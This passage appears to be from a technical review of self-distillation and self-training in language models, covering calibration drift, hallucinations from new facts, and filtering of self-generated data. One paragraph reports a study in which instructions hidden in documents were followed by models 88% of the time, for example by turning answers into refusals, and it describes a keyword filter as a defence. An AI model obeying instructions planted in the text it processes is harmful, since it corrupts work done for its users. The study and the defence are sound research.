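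The solution can still be useful. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B without any solution raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and training with a polished solution raised it by 3.1. The difference was too small to be convincing after correction for multiple comparisons. Replacing the polished solution with one for another problem lowered accuracy by about two points in a single run.

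### Fixed teachers and other repairs

Kim and colleagues got better results with a frozen teacher than with one that slowly followed the student. Even when the teacher moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each update, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They attribute this to the feedback loop a moving teacher creates. Shenfeld and colleagues had found lower scores with a frozen teacher, so the best choice probably depends on the task. The review describes a compromise that keeps the teacher frozen until the student has measurably improved.

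Asking the teacher to express doubt doesn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues told it to reason in full and express as much uncertainty as possible, uncertainty words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, far below 182.5, and the trained model still lost much of its accuracy. In *Steering the Teacher*, a prompt that asked for careful checking gave worse results than the ordinary prompt.

The review covers several newer methods that change the teacher's signal. One of them, AR-OPD, starts with the teacher's prediction given half of a worked solution and moves it 60% of the way towards its prediction given the full solution. If the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 8% with half the solution and 1% with all of it, the student's target is 8 − 0.6 × 7 = 3.8%. The method reduced the use of shortcuts from the solution by more than 20%.

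Purified OPSD shows a second teacher the solution without the problem. That teacher's predictions must come from the solution's text, so the method subtracts their influence. Another approach uses a critic model that copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. Giving the teacher a list of criteria for a good answer preserved variety but improved accuracy only a little.

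*Steering the Teacher* changes the teacher's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its predictions. The researchers averaged these states at points where the model was about to write words such as "wait" or "maybe", then subtracted the average at other points. Adding the difference to the teacher's states makes it more likely to reconsider. They used the same technique in reverse to make it less likely to refer to the solution. The student needs no adjustment after training.

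| Accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 52.5% | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| Purified OPSD | 59.4% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Steered teacher | 61.1% | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Both methods prevented most of the loss, but neither clearly improved on the original models. The largest gain, 1.7 points, amounts to about six of 360 answers. Robert and Qader warn that competition scores based on 30 problems are fragile. They also point out that no study has compared all the main kinds of help on the same models and tests.

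### From mathematics to conversation

Most of these experiments use problems with a checkable final answer. None shows that a chat model trained on solution-guided answers will state more false facts without a hedge, though this is reasonable to infer, because a teacher with a reference text also has grounds for confidence that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing it by tracing overconfident numerical ratings in science questions and tool use to the same gap in information between teacher and student.

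In a thinking model's reasoning, an uncertainty word like "wait" often starts a check that can change the result, while a word like "perhaps" in a chat answer mainly shows the reader how far to trust a claim. Many products keep the reasoning separate from the reply, so a model could lose the habit of starting these checks without its replies sounding any more certain.

Answers also became shorter, whereas in most of the earlier cases they grew longer, because the model was given the solution and didn't need a long search. Some of Yang and colleagues' 2024 rewrites grew longer even though the model was given a reference answer. A developer therefore can't use growing length as a warning sign for this kind of drift.

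Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a chat model on factual answers, one on answers written with a reference text in view and the other on answers written without it. They would remove false statements from both sets and match the lengths of the answers. They could then ask both models about unfamiliar facts and count the false statements each makes without a hedge.

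## Confidence after repeated rounds of self-training

A model can become overconfident while hedging its wording as much as before, because its confidence also shows in the probabilities it gives its answers. Sumit and colleagues tracked these probabilities while a small model trained on its own answers for five rounds. Its accuracy barely changed, but its confidence rose and its most confident answers became less reliable.

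### Two ways confidence can fail

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, calculate it by sorting n answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

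Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 98%, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 57%, and 20 of them are right. Then:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.98| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.57| = 0.175

This model is overconfident, but its confidence is useful because its higher-confidence answers are right twice as often as its lower-confidence ones. Temperature scaling can correct the overconfidence. A developer uses questions with known answers to choose a new temperature, which changes the model's confidence but not its choice of answer. If the three unchosen options always share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of 2 lowers 98% confidence to 80% and 57% to 40%, and the ECE falls to zero.

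Another model might give all 100 answers a confidence of 60% and get 60 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Researchers detect this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

| | Confidence in 50 answers, 40 right | Confidence in 50 answers, 20 right | ECE | AUROC |
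|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 98% | 57% | 0.175 | 0.71 |
| The same model at temperature 2 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Model with uniform confidence | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

A model's calibration can improve even as its confidence rises. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, on-policy SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions from 90% to 97%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48 because accuracy rose more.

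### Five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking switched off, answer 3,000 trivia questions at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. They trained it for two passes on all its answers, right or wrong, and the new model answered the same questions in the next round. They tested on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, corrected for the model's general preference for some letters. They ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

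At the start, the model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.391. It gave 283 of the 600 answers a confidence of at least 99.9999%. Such a model's confidence has little room to rise, and almost anything that lowers it will also lower the ECE. The researchers therefore calibrated the model first by fitting a temperature on half of the test questions. The temperature averaged 10.5 and reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. After round five, they applied the same temperature and subtracted accuracy from average confidence. They call this difference drift, and a positive value means overconfidence.

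After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had fallen from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. Drift was +4.9 percentage points. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015, so the drift would have been easy to miss without the calibrated starting point.

The overall AUROC also hid a drop in accuracy, from 86.7% to 80.0%, on the fifth of the test where the model was most confident. Wrong answers there rose from 16 to 24 out of 120. Average precision, a ranking measure that gives the most confident answers more weight, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the confidence interval for the fall excluded zero in all three runs. A user who checks only the answers the model is unsure of would therefore miss more errors than before.

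### Fitting each answer twice

The zero-gradient result shows that training on exact samples should cause no systematic sharpening. Sumit and colleagues found two steps in their loop that broke the result's conditions, the second pass over each answer and the top-p truncation. To separate their effects, they tracked the entropy of the answers the model wrote for training, which fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds.

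| Training | Runs | Entropy kept per round | Drift after five rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 79.5% | +4.9 |
| Two passes, no truncation | 1 | 85.6% | +2.6 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 88.1% | −0.3 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| One pass, no truncation | 1 | 100.3% | −7.3 |

On a log scale, where the effects add up, dropping the second pass removes about 74% of the fall in entropy if truncation stays on and about 68% if it is already off. Truncation accounts for the remaining 26% to 32%.

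The run that trained twice on half the answers took as many steps as the single pass over all of them but lost more entropy, so repetition reduces entropy even when the number of steps is the same. That run lost much less entropy than the standard loop, which also trained on each answer twice but took more steps. Part of the apparent effect of repetition therefore comes from the additional training.

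A second pass sharpens the model because each question has only one sampled answer. Suppose the model is split evenly between answers A and B, and one pass moves it to 60% for the answer it sampled. Over many such questions, A and B remain equally common, but the entropy on each question falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. If a second pass moves the model to 70%, the entropy falls to 0.611, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the total drop in entropy. These shifts build up because the same questions return in every round.

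Truncation left only one token to choose from at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds. As the model became more confident, it produced less varied training data for the next round, which made the next model more confident still.

With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first batch and 0.296 in the fifth. This supports the explanation, though it comes from a single run. The model started out calibrated but still ended underconfident, with average confidence on the test questions 7.3 points below accuracy. The standard loop ended overconfident, by a smaller margin.

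The researchers suggest that fitting tokens the model already expects raises its confidence, while giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of lowers it. That would fit another result, in which training on several exact samples per question produced underconfidence of 6.9 points with two samples and 12.9 with four. They recommend fitting each answer once and sampling without truncation. In their own results, however, a single pass with truncation ended closer to the calibrated start, and did so in three runs instead of one.

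### Matching entropy without labels

If self-training mainly changes the overall level of confidence, a new temperature should correct it. Fitting one normally requires questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues instead chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions equal to that of the calibrated starting model. For example, if the starting model averages 1.0 nats over the four options and the trained model averages 0.9 at the old temperature, a higher temperature brings the average back to 1.0. The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels beyond those used once to set the starting temperature.

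The table gives the ECE after five rounds, or for one run on the larger Qwen3-8B in the last row:

| Training | Starting temperature | Entropy matching | Temperature refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| One pass | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

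Entropy matching did about as well as refitting on labels. But neither method helped in the standard loop, so the best evidence for entropy matching comes from the runs that drifted furthest. Small differences in the table mean little because, with ten bins and 300 questions in each half of the test, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 by chance.

Matching the model's old entropy works here because accuracy hardly changed. If training had raised accuracy from 57% to 75%, higher confidence would have been justified, and this method would have made the model underconfident.

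In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used temperature scaling to match the confidence of assistant models to that of the better-calibrated pretrained models they were built from. When the two models chose different answers, the pretrained model's confidence in its own answer was a poor guide to whether the assistant was right, so they fitted the temperature only on questions where both models agreed. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for a temperature fitted on labels. A developer whose self-training does improve accuracy would need a similar correction.

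The focal loss in the table gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. It raised AUROC to 0.742 but left the model underconfident by 13.2 points. Entropy matching removed most of that error and kept the improvement in AUROC. The half-data run reached an AUROC of 0.721 with the ordinary loss. Three seeds are too few to show that the focal loss does better than training less.

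### Why reference answers overshot

Keeping original data in the training set is the main defence against model collapse, so Sumit and colleagues tried replacing half of each round's answers with the dataset's reference answers. This made the model underconfident, with a drift of −19.0 points. At the starting temperature, it was right 56.9% of the time, but its average confidence was about 38%. A single run with a quarter of the answers replaced also overshot into underconfidence, by 13.9 points.

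This probably happened because the model's overconfidence was corrected twice. The reference answers often contradicted answers the model was sure of, and training on them made it spread its probability more widely. This improved calibration before temperature scaling, with raw ECE falling by 0.072 to about 0.32. But the starting temperature of about 10 had already been chosen to remove the original overconfidence, so dividing the softer scores by the same number lowered the model's confidence too far.

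The ranking of answers by confidence did not get worse. Accuracy in the most confident fifth was 88.1%, slightly higher than at the start, and fitting a new temperature reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.074. Mixing in reference data is therefore still reasonable, as long as the developer recalibrates afterwards.

### Revising answers without training

Some research on "self-improvement" involves no training between rounds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B-chat and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama answer general-knowledge questions, write feedback on their answers and revise them over several rounds. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first. The models' parameters stayed the same, so these changes must have come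 from the growing prompt, which contained their earlier answers and feedback.

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, nearly doubled to 0.629 over five turns in which it built on its own answers. Its ECE generally fell when it answered the same question independently each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE stayed at about 0.33 when it built on its answers and dropped almost to zero when it answered independently.

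Huang and colleagues trained both models, but only once, and on an existing self-correction dataset instead of the answers from their rounds. After training, Llama-2 was more accurate and better calibrated than with plain prompting. The DeepSeek model was less accurate than in any of its other conditions, and its calibration error was among the highest. These mixed results are weak evidence about the effects of training a model on its own answers round after round.

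They also tested when to recalibrate during the prompting rounds, using a small network that predicts a suitable temperature. According to the abstract, recalibrating at every round worked best, but in the results section and conclusion, the lowest ECE comes from recalibrating once, after the last round. Recalibrating every round left ECE relatively high. For Llama-2, it gave the best accuracy but a higher ECE than no recalibration.

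The later result is easier to explain, because each revision changes the answers and makes the previous temperature out of date. The new temperatures did not affect training in the Qwen3 experiment either, so a developer who releases only the final model needs only the final temperature. Recalibrating every round is useful when people use the intermediate models, or when the models' confidence is used to select the next training set.

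### Training on answers that passed a check

Many developers train a model only on its answers that reach a correct final result. This could in principle make the model overconfident, because it never trains on its failures. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of this training on mathematics problems. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and taking the probability of "yes". Their own method also trained the model to answer this question, with "yes" as the target for its correct solutions and "no" for its wrong ones.

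| ECE | Before training | After training on correct solutions | With yes-or-no questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |

Only Qwen3-4B became much worse calibrated after training on correct solutions, even though its AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.765. A rise in calibration error is therefore possible but far from certain. The yes-or-no questions helped the larger models but made the smallest one considerably worse.

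Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, got a larger improvement with a similar mixture of training data. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct answers to arithmetic and trivia questions, on labelled answers to classification questions, and on verdicts on whether its own attempts were right or wrong. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts about whether a model's own answers are correct can calibrate the model. If the model is right on 60% of a certain kind of question, 60% of the targets are "yes", and the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. However, the verdicts come from known answers, so this self-training uses outside information.

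### When a model judges its own answers

Without known answers, a model has to judge its own answers, and it tends to be too generous. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this with six open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the options given as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message.

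Models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The headline figure of up to 26% therefore applies only to the phrase measure. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures.

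When a model selects its own training data, its bias towards its own answers matters most if the selection uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer keeps every answer that the model rates at 80% or higher. A wrong answer that the model would rate at 65% if it were presented as a user's gets about 83% when presented as the model's own, so it enters the training set. The bias could also favour a model's rewrite over the human answer it replaces.

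The increase in confidence can also worsen the ranking of a model's own answers, because it is not the same for every answer. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as a user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not train models on these judgements, so the effect on training is an inference. Their remedy, presenting the answer as the user's, is easy to try and cut the ECE on the same questions by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked.

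The Qwen3-1.7B experiment includes one direct test of selection by confidence. Sumit and colleagues trained on the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident in, measured by its probabilities instead of a stated rating. Drift reached +4.6 points, compared with −0.3 for a random half, and entropy fell faster. This was a single run, but the direction of the result makes sense because the filter keeps the answers with the least uncertainty.

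Training a model to correct its confidence using its own judgement of its answers can still improve its calibration. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, started from the finding that when a model is asked whether its answer is correct, the probability it gives to "true" is more reliable than the confidence it states. They used that probability as a training signal, without any labels, and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of four small models by 56% to 78%.

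## When self-generated targets reduce or add factual errors

A training answer can be entirely true and still make a model less accurate. If a person or a stronger model writes an answer containing facts the student model never learned, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to state them anyway, and it may then state other things it has no basis for. Self-generated targets largely avoid this because the model could already produce them. But they can include false statements, and training on those makes the model more likely to repeat them.

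### Facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer factual questions. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and each time recorded the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was always right, maybe known if it was only sometimes right, weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if no answer was ever right.

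They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A linear fit describes the pattern well:

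accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / training set size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / training set size)

With a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers for those facts with "I don't know" had a larger effect. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, the model trained to say "I don't know" gave 36 right answers instead of 43, but only 22 wrong ones instead of 57.

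Training only on highly known facts gave lower accuracy than training on maybe-known facts (40.5% compared with 43.6%), because the model got less practice at recalling facts it only partly knew. Any method that keeps only a model's most consistent answers could have the same weakness.

### The model's own answers as a remedy

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, moved from one-line answers to whole biographies. They scored these with FActScore, the percentage of a text's separate claims that a reference source supports. In a pilot with Llama-2 7B, they compared the model's own biographies with ones it wrote after a search tool had put relevant documents in its prompt. The search-assisted biographies were far more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4, but they were worse training material:

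| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| SFT on own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on search-assisted biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO on own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO preferring search-assisted biographies to own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

The two SFT results differ by only about two points, on 183 people, but the collapse in the last row is hard to dismiss. It also illustrates the conditioning gap, because the student learned to write from memory with the same amount of detail. Plain SFT on the model's own text did not improve accuracy. The only gain came from ranking that text with a fact-checker, which brings in outside information.

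The full FLAME method, tested on Llama-2 70B, uses the model's own answers for questions that need facts and human answers for the rest. After SFT on this mix, wrong facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Lin and colleagues then compared two kinds of DPO. Self-rewarding pairs on top of ordinary SFT made answers 64% longer on AlpacaEval and raised wrong facts to 35.0 per biography, with 24.6 correct ones. FLAME added pairs ranked by a search-based fact-checker and produced 28.5 wrong facts and 25.9 correct ones. GPT-4 rated the two models' general answers about equally.

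### Tying the model to an earlier snapshot

A developer who wants the model to learn new facts can't replace them with what it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, kept the dataset's answers and changed the loss. They sorted facts as Gekhman and colleagues had, trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out a separate set of highly known facts. The model had answered the held-out facts reliably before training, so wrong answers afterwards were errors caused by training.

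With ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts within a pass or two, as it picked up the question-and-answer format. Its accuracy then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Their remedy adds a self-distillation term to the SFT loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ τ² · mean over tokens of KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_θ / τ) )

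L_task is the SFT loss, and z_teacher and z_θ are the scores that the teacher and the model being trained give every token. The teacher is a frozen snapshot of the same model after one pass over the known facts, so it has learned the format but none of the new facts. The weight λ was 1 and the temperature τ was 0.5. The teacher's prompt contains nothing extra, so there is no conditioning gap. The teacher writes no text, and training uses the model's own predictions only as a restraint.

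When a fact is new to the model, the two parts of the loss push its probability in opposite directions. Suppose the dataset places an unfamiliar town in Greece, while the snapshot gives Greece a probability of 5% and Italy 95%. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 100%, but with the extra term, the two parts balance when Greece has about 63%. The model still answers "Greece" when it picks its most likely answer, but its probabilities change less than under ordinary SFT. If real training comes close to this balance, the model ends up assigning lower probabilities to new facts than to old ones, which accuracy alone would not show.

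| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation term | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only, ordinary SFT | – | 95.8% |

This lowered accuracy on the new facts by about one point. A weight of 1.5 protected old facts better but made the new ones take considerably longer to learn. If a developer doesn't want the model to learn new facts, training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, protects old facts slightly better. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary SFT ended 11 to 12 points below training on known facts alone, while self-distillation ended 2 to 3 points below.

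The benefit was smaller on realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca and tested it on related facts. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with SFT but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. A judge model also preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often, so self-distillation did not make it a worse assistant.

*MixSD* (2026) uses a related method to teach a model new facts. It replaces the dataset's answers with wording that the original model is already likely to produce, taking some tokens from a copy of the model that has the correct answer in its prompt.

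### Why new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts overwrite old ones the model stores in a similar way. To test this, they invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned every invented fact for both kinds of place. Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while the random codes never lowered it by more than 4.

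With 10,000 facts, they also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by code. The loss grew as the model's internal representations of the invented places became more similar to those of real cities. It rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, then 7.2, and finally 10.3 for the most name-like names.

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Each subject has an internal vector k, and each answer has an output vector u. One training step on a new subject with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by:

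change in score = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and angle brackets mark an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, in proportion to how similar the two places' vectors are. This also suggests why penalising parameter changes helped much less than self-distillation. The interference runs along the output directions. A KL term restrains changes in those directions, but a general limit on parameter change doesn't target them.

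The random codes don't fully rule out a learned habit, because a model could learn to guess when it sees a code and behave normally when it sees a name, which would produce the same contrast. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning unknown facts hurt accuracy on kinds of question absent from training, such as who founded a company, though the effect was less than half as strong (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). Probably interference causes most of the loss in accuracy and a general change in behaviour adds to it.

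### False beliefs that return as targets

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the benefit of FLAME's supervised stage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 3,500 instructions, either with human answers or with the model's own answers to factual questions. In biographies of 500 people, sources supported 36.0% of the claims after training on human answers and 34.0% after training on the model's own. The researchers point out that a base model's answers contain both guesses and stable false beliefs, and that FLAME treats both as knowledge. They did not test FLAME's DPO stage, which uses a fact-checker.

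Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to accept its own false statements, even when its final answers are right. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models on questions about stories or general knowledge, rewarding only the final answer. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. The researchers turned false statements from rewarded answers into multiple-choice questions and tested the models before and after the update. The models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose the false statement, compared with 0.2 points for false statements on questions outside training.

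Training reinforced false statements even when the model retracted them. If the model placed Mount Everest in Arizona in its reasoning and then corrected itself, the reward still raised the probability of every token, including the mistake. The effect was strongest on hard questions because the training method, GRPO, scales each reward by how unusual it is among several attempts. If one attempt in eight is right, that attempt, including any false statements in it, gets a weight of about 2.6, but if seven are right, each gets only about 0.4.

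The models also became 7 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was the correct option. A KL penalty reduced the memorisation by only half a point, but its weight was 0.001, so the result is weak evidence about how a stronger penalty would perform. Multiple choice makes recall easier, so the models may repeat these statements less often in their own writing.

Errors in reasoning may matter less than errors of fact. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on long reasoning that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% reached after training on correct reasoning. The model seems to have learned how to work through a problem without memorising the wrong answers. A false fact, such as a wrong birthplace, teaches no such method, so training on it has no benefit to offset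 the error.

### Questions a model writes about a document

Putting a document in the prompt should make a model rely less on its own beliefs. Many developers therefore have a model write questions about a text and answer them from the text, then train on the pairs. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) found problems in both the questions and the answers of such pairs.

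Of the questions Qwen3-4B wrote about a research paper, 13.3% had no reliable support in the text, compared with 10.2% for medical records and 0.6% for a larger set of papers. The model also left prompt templates unfilled in up to 13.8% of cases. Qwen3-32B filled in every template, but 11.8% of its questions about the research paper still lacked reliable support.

The questions covered most of the text early on, then kept returning to the same passages. Adding a banner that called a dull paragraph the most important passage raised that paragraph's share of questions from 25% to 36%. When the researchers scattered a fake fragment of leftover web markup through the documents, between 53% and 85% of questions were about the fragment, averaged over six models. Even if every question-answer pair is accurate, the student can end up learning mostly about leftover markup.

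Instructions hidden in the text distorted the answers because models followed them in 88% of cases on average, for example by replacing an answer with a refusal. Larger models sometimes followed them more often. When the text prohibited summaries but the task was to write one, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed the text 26% of the time and Qwen3-32B obeyed it 95% of the time.

Assigning each question to a particular sentence cut the share of questions about the fake markup to between 17% and 53%, though such questions can miss facts that span several sentences. Deleting sentences that matched a list of keywords and patterns cut the rate of following hidden instructions to 13% and removed almost no ordinary text, but an instruction in unexpected wording could still get through. Alimaskina and colleagues studied only the pairs, so harm to a student model trained on them is an inference, though a reasonable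 one given how often small models spoil correct answers when they rewrite them.

### Letting the model check itself

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) asked whether a model could filter its own answers without reference solutions, tools or a stronger model. The model writes eight answers to each question and checks each one in three ways. It guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is completely correct. It repeats each check five times, and an answer enters the supervised fine-tuning data only if it passes all 15 checks.

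The table shows Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy on two mathematics competitions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test:

| Training | AIME26 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 39.3% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| With all three checks | 69.3% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 49.0% |

Training on unfiltered answers also helped in mathematics and science, raising AIME26 to 62.3% and GPQA to 56.1%, but it made programming worse. The filter therefore accounts for only part of the gains in mathematics and science. Sharpening, from sampling at temperature 0.8 with truncation, may explain some of the rest. The structure of the checks also mattered. Filtering with a single question about correctness, also asked five times, gave 64.7% on AIME26.

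Repeated checks work best against careless mistakes. If the model wrongly approves an answer 90% of the time and the 15 verdicts are independent, the answer passes all of them only 21% of the time. But a stable false belief can pass all 15, and it can also pass the agreement filter of Stein and colleagues. Lee and Liang warn that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes, fit the checker's preferences too closely and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. Confidence can rise without accuracy, as it did in the five-round Qwen3-1.7B experiment. Lee and Liang mostly tested reasoning, so their gains are little evidence that the method makes biographies more accurate.

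### A wrong birthplace and two filters

In a hypothetical example, the chemist Clara Weiss was born in Graz, but a model has learned that she was born in Vienna. The model generates a biography containing this error, and a developer wants to use the biography for training.

In a consistency check, the model gives Clara Weiss's birthplace 16 times, once as its most likely answer and 15 times as random samples. All 16 answers are Vienna, which is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and more sampling will not expose it. The biography would probably also pass the checks in Self-Verified Distillation. It clearly answers the question "Who was Clara Weiss?" The prompt for the factual check instructs the model to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure, and in the final check the model compares the biography with its own reasoning, which also gives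 Vienna.

An external check removes the claim because her encyclopedia page lists Graz. But this check has a different weakness, because it keeps guesses that happen to be right. Suppose the biography also gives her birth year as 1871, which is correct, but the model produces that year only once in ten attempts. The page confirms the date, so the filter keeps it, and training on it encourages guessing.

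| Claim in the model's own text | Consistency check | External check |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model recalls it reliably | Keeps | Keeps |
| True, but a lucky guess | Removes | Keeps |
| False, and the model repeats it reliably | Keeps | Removes |
| False, and the model's answers vary | Removes | Removes |

An external check also removes true claims when it can't find a source, which will happen most often with obscure people.

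Becker and colleagues built one filter of each kind. Evidence Rewrite checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia and rewrites them using only the supported claims. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answers. For each claim, it prompts the model with five questions and samples two answers to each. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get an answer that agrees with it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The human answer gives Clara Weiss's birthplace as Graz, but the model always answers Vienna, so the filter deletes the birthplace. This removes a true fact from the student's training targets without adding the false one.

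They also tested a cheaper filter, which keeps the claims in human answers that the model finds likely. These are the results for the 500 biographies, with the unsupported claims worked out from the published percentages:

| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unfiltered | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Model's own, unfiltered (FLAME) | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
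| Model's own, Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Human, likely claims only | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
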